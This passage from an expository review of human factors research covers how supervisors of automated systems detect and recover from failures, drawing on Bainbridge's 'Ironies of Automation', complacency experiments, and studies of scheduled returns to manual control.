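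The most important limit on the recovery result is that a message box announced every breakdown. Participants never had to notice a breakdown themselves, so the experiment tested recovery but not detection. The crew of the Boeing 747 over the Pacific had no such message. In a case like theirs, an override might help more, if the prospect of using it makes people watch more carefully. It might also not help at all, because an operator who hasn't noticed the problem won't press the key.

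All the participants were students, and they had at most a few hours of practice at each level. A professional who had watched the same robot for two years would know much better how it behaves, but might also trust it too much to check it. The experiment can't show which effect would matter more.

### Why the two studies disagree about awareness

The game and the robot experiment gave different results on whether high levels of automation help people understand the situation. In the game, comprehension was better when the computer made or shared the choice. With the robot, scores on projection questions were highest under action support, fell at the intermediate levels and rose slightly at the high ones.

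The two tasks put different demands on attention. Game players had to watch many boxes moving at different speeds and repeatedly decide which to eliminate. Kaber and Endsley suggest that planning and selecting left players less time to observe the boxes. When a computer chose the boxes, players had more time to look around and learned more about the state of the game.

The robot handled one container at a time and followed much the same steps with each, so operators had much less to keep track of. The harder part was knowing what the arm would do next. People steering the arm knew this because they were about to do it themselves, but once the computer took over the movements, they had to predict them.

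The questions on which the automation levels differed fit this explanation. In the game, they were about priorities and completed work, which a player can learn by looking around. With the robot, they were about future events, such as the arm's next sequence of moves. High automation may therefore help a person who has too much to watch and harm a person whose main difficulty is predicting the machine. Someone in charge of several drones is probably more like the game player, while someone following a single drone is probably more like the robot's operator. The small samples could also explain some of the disagreement.

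Kaber, Onal and Endsley conclude that intermediate levels of automation promoted better awareness than high ones, but their own awareness scores were lowest at the intermediate levels. Neither of the two studies found a significant difference in awareness between supervisory control and full automation.

### Other comparisons of the two modes

Kaber's dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, also included both supervisory control and full automation. Thirty people did a control task while watching a gauge, and the level of automation substantially affected their performance and situation awareness. Overall performance was better with batch processing than with supervisory control, full automation or any other mode. In that task, people therefore contributed more by planning the work from the start than by watching for a reason to interrupt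 it.

The planned MD-11 simulator study could have tested the two modes better than the target game did, because the runway change near Cali would have given pilots a strong reason to intervene, which the game lacked. Kaber had prepared about 45 awareness questions: 20 on perception, 16 on comprehension and 9 on projection. The project report contains no results from the study.

Toshiyuki Inagaki's analysis of engine-failure warnings during take-off, also in Scerbo and Mouloua's volume, shows how giving a human the final say can do harm. Above a certain speed, called V1, it is too late to stop safely on the runway. If the warning comes well below V1, the analysis favours leaving the decision to the pilot. If it comes so close to V1 that neither pilot nor computer could begin to stop in time, the analysis favours giving the computer authority to continue the take-off, because the pilot may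 reason that the engine failed before V1 and try to stop anyway.

Inagaki found that a better display could remove the computer's advantage in this last case. If the warning reads "go" instead of "engine failure", the pilot doesn't have to work out what to do. But there is also a brief period when the computer could still begin to stop in time and the pilot could not. During that period, even with the better display, whether the pilot or the computer is the better choice depends on the situation.

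Inagaki, Moray and Itoh then had 30 computer science students manage a simulated heating plant with leaking and broken pipes. In one mode, the computer could warn and advise but acted only on command. In the other, it could send a repair crew or shut down the plant by itself. The plant had far more accidents when the computer had to wait for a command. But the computer's warnings were sometimes wrong, and Inagaki concludes from the false shutdowns that people should keep some control to prevent them. People lost less water than the computer did when the fault was small, especially if the warnings were reliable, but the computer did better with severe faults. The students' authority was different from an override, but the results suggest that the value of human control depends on how quickly the fault does damage and how often the computer misjudges it.

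Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, came closer to testing detection. They report two experiments by Idaho National Laboratory on a simulated chemical plant, which researchers designed to be simple enough for students but similar in structure to an advanced nuclear reactor. The first experiment had 101 participants and four modes:

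- **Manual:** the operator did everything, which took many actions a minute to keep seven processes within their limits.
- **Intermediate:** the computer proposed actions, the operator chose one, and the computer carried it out.
- **Adaptable:** the operator could delegate any of four large tasks to the computer.
- **Fully automatic:** the computer did everything, and the operator watched and took manual control if necessary.

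Despite its name, the last mode was supervisory control with override, and none of the four was full automation in Endsley and Kaber's sense. The experiment compared people who could override with people who had more to do, so it can't show what the override itself contributed. The researchers expected the adaptable mode to combine good performance with good awareness, but it did no better than the intermediate one. They suspected that their students had too little training and too many adjustments to make to keep track of the whole process.

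The second experiment again compared manual, intermediate, adaptable and automatic modes, and measured how long the process stayed outside its limits. Unlike Kaber, Onal and Endsley's participants, these participants also had to detect and respond to failing automation. With more automation, the process spent less time outside its limits in normal operation, but participants had poorer situation awareness and performed worse after faults. Manual control was worse than automatic control in normal operation, but it was more stable and performed better once the automation failed. The adaptable mode performed better than the intermediate one in normal operation, but it did not improve awareness or the handling of faults. Le Blanc and colleagues note that failures under high automation were sometimes catastrophic.

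## Why do supervisors miss the moment to intervene?

A message box alerted the robot's operators to every breakdown. Supervisors often get no such alert and have to notice the problem themselves, because a machine that could detect its own mistake would usually have avoided it.

Researchers have four main explanations for why supervisors notice a problem late or not at all. Attention declines during a long watch (vigilance). People with other work to do check the machine too rarely (complacency). People understand a system less well when they watch it than when they control it (passive processing). And the machine may compensate for a fault so that the operator can't see it (poor feedback). These causes often act together, but a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, a rest break can restore a tired operator's attention without revealing a fault that the machine is compensating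 for.

### Long watches

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines before they began to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test in which a pointer moved round a blank dial, one step a second. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped two steps, and the participant had to press a key. Over a two-hour watch, participants missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 26 per cent in the second, and 27 or 28 per cent after that.

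*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes a much broader case against leaving people to watch machines. It cites Mackworth's work for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something that rarely changes. Mackworth's figures show a milder decline, most of which came early, and people still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps at the end. However, they had 24 jumps an hour to practise on, while an operator in a reliable plant may wait months for a failure.

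Boredom alone probably doesn't explain the decline. People who supervised a simulated, partly automated car for 40 minutes got worse at spotting hazards as the drive went on, and they did worse still when the monitoring was more demanding. They also reported high workload and stress. If boredom were the main problem, more demanding monitoring should have helped. The results fit better with the idea that watching uses up a limited supply of attention, so a supervisor who appears to be doing nothing may be getting tired.

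Making the operator do something during the watch doesn't necessarily help either. The classic method is to have the operator write readings in a log, but Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

### Other work to do

Unlike Mackworth's participants, who only had to watch and had no machine to rely on, supervisors usually have other duties and a machine that handles most problems without them. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested these conditions in two experiments with a total of 40 people. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had already described in more detail a 24-person version with competing tasks.

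Participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and manually moved fuel between tanks while an automatic system monitored four gauges. In each ten-minute block, 16 malfunctions pushed a pointer away from its normal position. When the automation detected one, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

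The experimenters varied how reliable the automation was:

- **Constant reliability:** the automation caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for half of this group, and 9 of the 16 in every block for the other half.
- **Variable reliability:** the automation alternated between those two levels every ten minutes.

The two groups performed about equally at first. From the second block on, the variable-reliability group did significantly better, and after the fourth it was catching more than 80 per cent of the failures. Averaged over the sessions, it caught about 82 per cent, compared with about 33 per cent for the constant-reliability group.

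For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off without correcting the green light, so participants had to find every malfunction themselves. The constant group improved but still did not reach the variable group's level.

When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and equally well whether reliability was constant or variable. That result is hard to explain by fatigue or a general faith in machines. It suggests that the constant-reliability group missed failures because they were attending to the joystick and the fuel. A late-1980s air traffic control simulation fits this pattern. Its participants had a monitoring task, and they were no worse at detecting conflicts that a computer aid had missed than when they had no aid for the same conflicts.

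In a companion experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of the three tasks at a time and planted small deviations in the automation's behaviour, such as a slow drift of the target. People later reported noticing 50 per cent of the deviations in tracking, 40 per cent in gauge monitoring and 25 per cent in fuel management. They may have noticed others and forgotten them, since they gave their reports only after a block had ended, and not after every block.

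The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. Varying the automation's reliability helped in the laboratory, but no plant manager would make a good control system less reliable for ten minutes in every twenty. Bainbridge had already rejected a similar idea, deliberately making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it.

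### Watching instead of steering

A person who is steering gets information through their hands that a watcher doesn't. If a car starts pulling to one side, the driver has to correct for it and may feel the correction before seeing any effect on the road.

Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, tested this on five student pilots, who used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target. The stick's position mainly set the cursor's speed, but at unpredictable moments the computer changed the controls so that the stick's position mainly set the cursor's acceleration, which is much harder to manage. The pilots had to pull a trigger as soon as they noticed the change. In half the trials, an autopilot steered and the pilots only watched. Wickens and Kessel had tuned the autopilot to follow the target about as accurately as each pilot did.

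The pilots noticed the change considerably faster when they were steering, but they also missed more changes. The table below averages the five pilots' individual results. A change counted as missed if a pilot did not report it within six seconds. For the side task, the pilots had to keep a second, unstable cursor centred with the other hand.

| Condition | Changes reported while steering | Changes reported while watching |
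|---|---|---|
| No side task | 48% | 69% |
| Easy side task | 40% | 64% |
| Hard side task | 35% | 52% |

Watchers also gave slightly more false alarms in the trials without a side task. Allowing for false alarms, Wickens and Kessel describe steering as only slightly less accurate than watching, and only three of the five pilots were consistently more accurate as watchers. Still, the experiment shows that people who control a system detect changes in it faster, not more accurately. Whether that makes them better at detecting changes depends on how quickly the fault does damage.

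Joystick recordings help explain the trade-off. After a change, the pilots began moving the stick faster before they reported anything, so their own movements gave them an early clue. Their detections accumulated rapidly for a little over a second and then slowed. By then, their corrections had reduced the error on the screen, which left less to see. The autopilot did not adapt to the change, so the error stayed visible and the watchers had time to find it.

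*The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (Kessel and Wickens, 1982) provides the clearer evidence. Eighteen people either steered or watched, and those who steered detected failures faster and more accurately. The five pilots in the earlier study had alternated between the two roles, so they could use what they had learned from steering when they watched. Wickens and Kessel had predicted that the advantage of steering would grow if different people did each job.

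Practice at steering also made people better at detecting changes when they later watched, but practice at watching did not help people who later steered. This is a problem for a plant whose next operators will never have run it by hand. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

Steering doesn't help with every kind of fault, though. Wickens and Kessel describe two earlier experiments with conflicting results. In Laurence Young's, watchers took two to five times as long as controllers to detect a change in how the system responded. In Arye Ephrath's landing simulator, watchers missed fewer failures than controllers and reacted sooner. Ephrath's failures gradually pushed the aircraft off its path, so pilots at the controls didn't have to steer in a new way and probably felt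 little through them, but they still had the extra work of steering. An operator guiding a robot arm by hand might likewise feel a worn joint, but not notice by feel that the arm was visiting the containers in a bad order.

Noticing a bad plan depends more on understanding. In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, and varied how much control the person kept. When the system failed, people who had left more of the decision to it had lower situation awareness and took longer to decide. They still perceived the basic information but understood it less well. Endsley and Kiris therefore thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, since people who had simply stopped looking would probably have missed the information itself.

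Passive processing doesn't always reduce comprehension, and it didn't in the target game. But people had fewer things to watch in the navigation task than in the game, so they had less to gain from not having to decide.

### Faults that the machine conceals

Automation can hide a fault by correcting for it, so even an alert, unhurried and well-informed operator may see nothing wrong. Bainbridge calls this camouflage. The controller holds the affected variable steady, so no warning trend appears until the fault is too large to control.

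China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747, fell towards the Pacific in February 1985 after one of its right-hand engines lost power while it was cruising at 41,000 feet. The stronger thrust on the left pulled the aircraft to the right, and the autopilot kept the wings level by turning the control wheel further and further to the left.

The crew knew about the engine and tried to restart it, and the captain was watching the airspeed fall. But they didn't notice how much the autopilot was correcting. Its corrections were already falling short when the captain disconnected it to lower the nose. The aircraft rolled over and dived to about 9,500 feet before the crew recovered. Everyone survived, but two people were seriously injured. The captain overrode the autopilot without knowing what correction it had been making or that someone would now have to make it by hand.

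The crew could see the evidence throughout in the position of the control wheel, but a slowly turning wheel attracts little attention, especially from people trying to restart an engine. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems monitor what they control for unusual movements and that they "fail obviously". An autopilot could, for example, sound a warning once it had used half of its available correction. Bainbridge argues that carrying on under difficulties while gradually getting worse is a bad quality in an automatic system, because the supervisor can't tell that anything has changed. Engineers often list this same quality as an advantage of people over machines.

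A machine can also go wrong without any fault to conceal. Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, discusses Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which a Soviet fighter shot down in 1983 after the airliner strayed off course. Barshi, a NASA researcher and pilot, thinks part of the likely cause was that the crew did not realise their autopilot had stayed in heading mode instead of changing to navigation mode. Nothing had broken, so to catch the error they had to notice that the mode had not changed.

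Barshi compares a supervisor's job to watching a coffee maker all night. To catch a failure, the person would need to know each stage of the machine's process, what should trigger the next one, and which stage it has reached. Barshi therefore wants displays to show the machine's current state, the changes it is about to make, and any change it can't make because a condition hasn't been met. Barshi quotes Dekker and Woods, who call the dangerous kind of automation "strong, silent, and wrong". Designers can't eliminate every error, but they can make the automation show what it is doing.

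Where the design falls short, Barshi asks controllers to maintain a "proper paranoia", always ready for the machine to do something unexpected. The advice is sensible, but the complacency experiments give little reason to expect that people can follow it for long while they have other work. In those experiments, Parasuraman and colleagues had told participants plainly that the automation would miss some malfunctions.

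### The jobs that automation leaves behind

Bainbridge mainly argues that these problems follow from how engineers divide the work. A designer who thinks people are slow and unreliable automates as much as possible. That leaves the hardest cases to the operator, who has to do whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, check that the automation works, and take over when it doesn't.

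The operator has to judge whether the computer is doing the work well, even though the computer is there because it does the work better than the operator. If it weighs many factors quickly, nobody can follow its calculations in real time, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. And if the designer chose a computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for the task, it's unclear why that judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

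An alarm can relieve the operator of watching for rare events, but someone then has to notice when the alarm stops working. Bainbridge accepts that the operator may need a slower computer with simpler methods, which would be easier to check, even if it is technically less efficient. Checking also adds to the operator's work. In an experiment by Ephrath that Bainbridge cites, a computer aid made overall performance worse because the operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer's decisions.

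Operators lose manual skill and knowledge of how the process behaves when they don't use them. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who overrides an automatic plant in an emergency doesn't get this preparation, even though the process is behaving oddly and needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to intervene, may require the most spending on training.

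Some operators seem to have reached similar conclusions on their own. Bainbridge knew of a plant where operators on the night shift would change over to manual control unless a manager was there.

*Ironies of Automation* is a short paper with few data of its own, and Bainbridge does not claim that human monitoring is always hopeless. Manual shutdown is reasonable if the process can safely be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is wrong. If a failure takes only seconds, even an attentive operator with an override key can't respond in time, so the response must be automatic. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant.

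*The ironies of human factors* (2025) revisits Bainbridge's paper and criticises the field that grew up around it. Human factors researchers tend to treat variation in what people do as a weakness to eliminate or control, but few of their usual solutions would work without it. An override, for example, exists to let somebody do what the designers did not plan.

### Does better automation make a takeover less likely?

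Endsley later generalized Bainbridge's last irony, arguing that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its supervisors are to know what they need to know and to take over successfully. Kaber and Endsley had made part of this argument in 1997, writing that complacency usually arises with highly reliable automation because people easily come to trust it.

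Pooled results from 18 experiments show that more automation tends to go with better routine performance, but lower situation awareness and worse performance when people have to return to manual control.

The evidence about reliability is weaker. In Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment, people whose automation always caught 14 of 16 malfunctions were not significantly worse at finding the rest than people whose automation always caught 9. Performance depended on whether reliability was constant, but apparently not on how high it was. However, there were only about six people at each constant level, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference. It also didn't test automation nearly as reliable as a modern autopilot.

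Even if Endsley's claim is right, better automation can still make the whole system safer. Suppose the machine handles a share *r* of all problems, and the person catches a share *d* of the remainder. The share that nobody catches is

missed problems = (1 − *r*)(1 − *d*)

If the machine handles 90 per cent of problems and an alert supervisor catches 80 per cent of the rest, 2 per cent get through. If a better machine handles 99 per cent and its complacent supervisor catches only 30 per cent of the rest, 0.7 per cent get through. The chance of a successful takeover has fallen by more than half, but so has the number of missed problems. But this calculation gives every problem equal weight. The few that a very good machine can't handle may be the strangest and most dangerous, in which case the supervisor's lack of readiness could do more harm than the extra reliability prevents.

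Similar arithmetic supports a defence of the supervisor. Looking at the gauges takes attention away from other work. If that attention is worth *c*, and a look has a probability *p* of catching a failure and preventing a loss *L*, the look is worthwhile only if *pL* is greater than *c*. When failures become ten times rarer, *p* falls too, and a sensible person looks less often. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who ran the heating-plant experiment, objected on these grounds to calling people complacent just because they miss failures, since somebody who checks as often as they should will still miss some.

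This defence doesn't fit all of Parasuraman and colleagues' results. Some participants had automation that missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes, so failures were not rare for them, yet they did no better than the others with constant reliability. The constant-reliability group also did no better than the variable-reliability group at tracking or fuel management, though they should have if they had moved their attention to where it was more useful. But the experimenters had told everyone to focus on those two tasks, so the participants who neglected the gauges were partly following instructions.

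*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how often people should look in a flight simulation of this kind. In this model, the best pattern of looking is the same whatever the automation's reliability, so high reliability doesn't justify checking less. When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than they could have. But their efficiency improved over time, when growing complacency should have reduced it. To tell a complacent supervisor from a sensible one, an experimenter has to record where people look and how often, as well as which failures they miss.

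## Do scheduled returns to human control keep operators ready?

If people respond worse to failures after watching for a long time, one remedy is to return control to them at scheduled times, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The robot arm's software might run the inspection for 40 minutes, hand it to the operator for 10, and then resume. These returns are meant to prepare the operator for corrections that may be needed later, whereas an operator starts an override to correct something at that moment.

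In experiments, ten minutes of manual control can make people much better at catching the automation's failures afterwards, though the gain fades. There is less evidence that scheduled returns improve situation awareness, and very little that they preserve manual skill.

### Returning all of the task or part of it

A designer can return the whole task to the operator or keep the computer's help with part of it. The robot's operator, for example, might get full manual control or only decision support. Decision support is easier and safer, and it gives the operator practice in the kind of choice an override requires. But it gives no practice with the SpaceBall, which the operator would have to use after a breakdown.

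Sharing a task can also create new work. Gluckman and colleagues studied this for a US Navy research programme on cockpits, in a paper collected in Morrison's *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program* (1993). They used a version of the flight simulation from the complacency experiments, in which people track a target, manage fuel and watch gauges. When the computer handled only some of the gauge faults, participants had to spot each fault and then work out whether it was theirs to fix, and their workload ratings rose.

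The researchers expected sharing to work better for fuel management, where the right action depends on the levels in several tanks and the state of the pumps. A person who stays partly involved can keep up as these change. By contrast, a person can take over watching gauges without knowing what happened earlier.

### Ten minutes by hand, ten minutes of watching

Scheduled returns to manual control are no use if people perform badly every time they get the task back. Parasuraman and colleagues tested whether this happens in 24 people who were not pilots. Each person completed four 30-minute sessions over two days. Everyone did all three tasks by hand for the first and last ten minutes of each session. During the middle ten minutes, the computer took over one task for three groups of six, with a different task automated for each group. The fourth group had no automation and spent that time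 on an unrelated reaction-time test.

When the computer handled one task, people did the other two roughly 7 to 19 per cent better, depending on the measure, even though they also had to monitor the automated task. The benefit was statistically reliable only in the first session. People kept improving at manual work but improved little when working alongside the automation. The researchers suspected that practice alone was not enough, and that people needed specific training in supervising an automated task.

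The return to manual control had no significant cost on any measure:

| Measure | First manual period | Manual period after automation |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking error (lower is better) | 135 | 128 |
| Time to respond to a gauge fault | 3.8 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
| Gauge faults detected | 86% | 83% |
| Fuel error (lower is better) | 464 | 443 |

This is reassuring, but practice may have hidden a small drop in manual performance after automation. People improved throughout the experiment, and the second manual period always came after the first. Parasuraman and colleagues could have used the fourth group to estimate how much people would have improved without any automation in between, but they did not make that comparison because they had found no drop to explain. Ten-minute averages would also hide a drop that lasted only a few seconds.

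### How a manual interlude affects monitoring

The strongest evidence for scheduled returns comes from *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996). Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand for three 30-minute sessions, while an imperfect computer monitored the engines. After 40 minutes, everyone in one group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes. In a second group, only those who had been missing too many of the computer's failures did so. The engine task stayed automated throughout for the remaining participants.

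An experiment with the same design, described in Morrison's collection, tested 18 people who were not pilots. All three groups caught about 35 per cent of the failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups eligible for a period of human control averaged about 62 per cent after it. In the first ten minutes after the computer resumed control, they caught about 60 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent for the group without such a period.

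The advantage shrank over the remaining 40 minutes, as detection fell at about the same rate as it had at the start of the experiment. Another group took over the engine task twice in a two-hour run, after 40 minutes and again after 70, and detection improved both times. Experienced pilots caught more failures overall than the other participants, but pilots who had an interlude still did better afterward than pilots who had none.

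If each return resets the decline, a designer can work out how often to schedule one. Suppose people catch 65 per cent of failures just after a return, and the rate falls by five percentage points every ten minutes. The computer must then hand the task back after 30 minutes to keep the rate from dropping below 50 per cent. If each return lasts ten minutes, the person does the work by hand a quarter of the time.

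It isn't clear why the interlude helped. People may have learned to spot the faults more easily, been reminded how often faults occurred, or benefited from a change of routine. The comparison group had no break, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. One extra group could have spent the ten minutes on unrelated work, and another could have received a list of the failures they had missed. If the list worked as well as the interlude, operators could stay alert without taking over.

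The interlude also let people practice almost exactly what they had to do afterwards, since the gauges and the faults were the same. Steering the robot arm is less direct practice for noticing that the software has chosen the wrong container. Wickens and Kessel found that practice at steering helped people who later watched, which is encouraging, but those people were looking for a change in how the controls behaved, not for a bad plan.

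### Supervisory control on a timetable

Kaber's 1996 dissertation experiment scheduled periods of supervisory control while people did a control task and watched a gauge. *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance* (Kaber and Endsley, 2004) reports the results. The task was automated for 0, 20, 40, 60 or 100 per cent of a trial. The other levels of automation tested were batch processing, shared control, blended decision making and full automation.

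In the 40 per cent condition with supervisory control, for example, the computer ran the task for a total of four minutes in every ten while the person watched and could intervene. The person did the task by hand for the other six.

The level of automation and the share of automated time affected different things:

| Measure | Effect of the level | Effect of the automated share |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the control task | Large, and best with batch processing | Small |
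| Situation awareness | Large, and higher at intermediate levels | Small |
| Workload | Small | Large, and lower with more automation |
| Gauge monitoring | Small | Large, and better with more automation |

These results give little support to the idea that manual periods keep operators informed. More time in manual control made people busier and worse at watching the gauge, with little effect on how well they understood the main task. What the automation did between the manual periods mattered more. The results don't contradict the benefit that Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found, because situation awareness is not the same as catching failures. The experiment also spread 30 people over 15 combinations of automation level and schedule, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

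The best level of automation depended on the schedule. Batch processing was the best level overall, and continuous automation was the best schedule, but batch processing was not the best level under continuous automation. A designer therefore can't assume that the best level from one experiment will work well with the best schedule from another.

Kaber and Endsley found higher situation awareness at intermediate levels of automation, but no better performance or lower workload. Performance was best with low-level automation. Later summaries can make these findings sound more favourable. Johnson (2025), for example, describes them as showing that intermediate levels and adaptive automation improved performance and supported situation awareness.

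### Which functions to hand back, and who decides

Each level in Kaber's experiment automated several functions at once, so the results can't show which function a person should get back. Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues (2002), in *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages*, tried to study the functions separately. Forty students directed simulated air traffic while monitoring a gauge. Depending on the group, the computer could help with one of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, making decisions or carrying out actions. It switched its help on and off according to how well the student monitored the gauge.

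People adapted better when the computer switched its help on and off for gathering information or carrying out actions than for analysis or decisions. Kaber and colleagues had expected this because they thought automation that comes and goes may seem unreliable to the operator. Earlier work had also found that people cope better with unreliable information than with unreliable decisions.

The functions that are easiest to pass back and forth on a schedule are not the ones an operator most needs to judge the machine's plan. An operator who regularly takes back only the job of sending instructions to aircraft may become quick at sending them but still not notice that two planned routes conflict.

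Turning a decision aid on and off can still be useful if the timing is right. Brian Hilburn and colleagues gave experienced air traffic controllers a computer aid that planned descents and suggested ways to avoid conflicts. The controllers' workload rose less when the aid was available only in heavy traffic than when it was always or never available. In effect, they took back the planning whenever traffic was light.

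Clamann used a similar simulation, also with 40 people, to compare a computer that suggested each change of control with one that imposed it. During the automated periods, people performed better when the computer had only suggested the change. Clamann had expected suggestions to work badly for analysis and decisions, because considering a suggestion adds mental work, but found no sign of this. But the advantage appeared while the automation was on, so it doesn't show that people work better by hand after agreeing to take over.

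Another experiment in Morrison's collection controlled the timing of switches more carefully. In some sessions, people chose when to hand the tracking task to the computer, which kept it for two minutes each time. In others, the computer made the switches at times another participant had chosen, after an on-screen warning. Switching slightly impaired performance in both cases, but less when people chose the timing themselves. These preliminary results suggest that letting operators choose when to switch helps even when the number of switches is the same.

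Operators don't always choose well, though. In a longer simulation from the same collection, people could automate the tracking task whenever they liked. As they grew tired, their fuel management got much worse, and those who managed fuel worst seldom used the automation. A tired supervisor might be just as slow to ask for a spell of manual control, or might refuse one that would help.

Instead of following a schedule, a system can shift tasks between the person and the computer based on the person's measured performance, but researchers have responded to poor monitoring in opposite ways. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy gave more work to people who missed too many failures, whereas Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, gave less work to people who were monitoring poorly. Their participants supervised a drone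 and a ground vehicle, and the computer took over target recognition only if a participant was noticing too few changes on a map. People noticed more changes and reported lower workload this way than when the computer always recognised the targets.

Operators who miss events because they have too little to do may need more work, while those who miss them because they have too much to do need help. Counting missed events doesn't show which problem an operator has, and a fixed schedule for returning control to operators doesn't account for either.

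*Situation Awareness Implications of Adaptive Automation* explores a more direct trigger, the controller's situation awareness. The researchers measured it by freezing each trial three times to ask SAGAT questions. This is practical in a simulator, but real air traffic can't be frozen, so a working system would need a different measure.

### Badly timed and frequent switches

Returning control to the operator at the wrong moment may bring no benefit. In Scerbo and Mouloua's volume, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn describe an hour-long simulation with 24 pilots. The tracking task was hard for the first and last 20 minutes, as in take-off and landing, and easy in between. The computer monitored the engines, but imperfectly.

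One group took over engine monitoring from the computer for ten minutes during the easy phase and got help with tracking during the difficult phases. A second group had the opposite arrangement, so they got the extra work when they were already busy. A third group had neither the extra work nor the help. The first group performed better than the other two on all three tasks and reported lower workload. It also caught more engine failures, including in the last 20 minutes, when the computer was monitoring the engines again. The second group did no better than the third.

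The experiment shows the value of timing more clearly than the value of the return, because the well-timed group also had help with tracking in the last 20 minutes. That help left its members more attention for the engines. To measure how much the return contributed, Parasuraman and colleagues would have needed a group with the well-timed return but no tracking help.

In *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation* (Scallen, Hancock and Duley, 1995), six pilots alternated with a computer on a tracking task every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. They tracked more accurately with 15-second periods than with 60-second ones, but cycle length made no significant difference in the first 15 seconds after each return to manual control. The extra error in the 60-second periods therefore presumably built up later, as the pilots turned to their other tasks or grew tired of tracking.

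Hadley, Prinzel and colleagues repeated the comparison with nine graduate students, also in Scerbo and Mouloua's volume. The students too tracked most accurately with 15-second periods, but they reported lower workload with 60-second periods. In the first five seconds after taking over, their average tracking error was also higher with 15-second periods (23.3) than with 60-second ones (17.8). Scallen and colleagues may have missed a similar early difference because they averaged over 15 seconds.

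A badly tuned automatic trigger might switch control of a robot arm every 15 seconds, though a sensible timetable would not. Even at a slower pace, each return to human control requires two handovers, one to the person and one back to the machine. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2013) gives the burden of these handovers as the reason why regular cycling is a problematic strategy in the long term. Better displays can help. One of the Navy programme's studies found that people returned to manual control more smoothly when they could act directly on the objects on the screen than when they used a more complicated interface.

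### Does practice during the shift preserve skill?

Scheduled returns might also keep operators from losing the ability to do the job by hand. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* lists maintaining skills among the benefits of adaptive automation and cites seven studies for the list as a whole. Two of them are the 1996 interlude experiment, which lasted 90 minutes, and the study by Scallen and colleagues, in which each pilot flew nine five-minute trials. Experiments this short can show whether operators stay alert, but not whether they keep a skill that would otherwise fade over months.

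The same limit applies to the finding that ten minutes of automation did no harm to manual performance. Morrison's collection turns this into a design guideline that relatively short cycles have no negative consequences for manual skills. That is probably true, but ten minutes is too short for almost anyone to forget how to use a joystick. The guideline doesn't help determine how much practice a person needs if the computer does the work all year.

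Pooled studies of skill retention found little loss within a day of training and a large loss after a year without practice. People tended to lose cognitive skills more than physical ones. Stephen Casner and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2014 when they tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had retained their hand-flying and instrument-scanning skills fairly well, despite rarely practising them. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next step in navigation, and recognising instrument failures.

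Operators who practise only the physical work when they take back control may therefore be maintaining the skill that least needs practice. An airline pilot who flies by hand but follows a route displayed by the computer gets little practice at working out where the aircraft is. Decision support may have a similar weakness, because an operator who accepts the computer's options without working anything out gets little practice too. Operators might get better practice by planning the next few containers before seeing the computer's proposal, and then comparing the two.

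Operators can also practice in a simulator, which can present rare failures that a routine spell of manual control would almost never include, and where mistakes do no damage. But they don't learn there what the actual plant is doing that day. Airlines use both simulators and manual control on the job. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged them to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand in ordinary service, for example when workload is low, as well as in training.

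### The price of the manual minutes

Even a well-timed return to human control lowers performance if the computer does the job better than the person. In the simulated chemical plant, manual control was worse than automatic control while everything worked. With scheduled returns, performance drops regularly in exchange for a better response to failures that may never happen.

Suppose an operator takes over for ten minutes in every 50, or a fifth of the time. The automation makes one serious mistake per 100 hours of running, and an uncaught mistake costs 1,000 units. The manual periods raise the operator's chance of catching a mistake from 35 to 60 per cent. In an average hour, the computer is in control for 0.8 hours, so the saving is

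0.8 × 0.01 × 0.25 × 1,000 = 2 units

The person is in control for the other 0.2 hours. The schedule is therefore worthwhile only if an hour of manual work adds less than 10 units of loss compared with an hour of automatic work. If the automation makes mistakes one-tenth as often, the limit falls to 1 unit.

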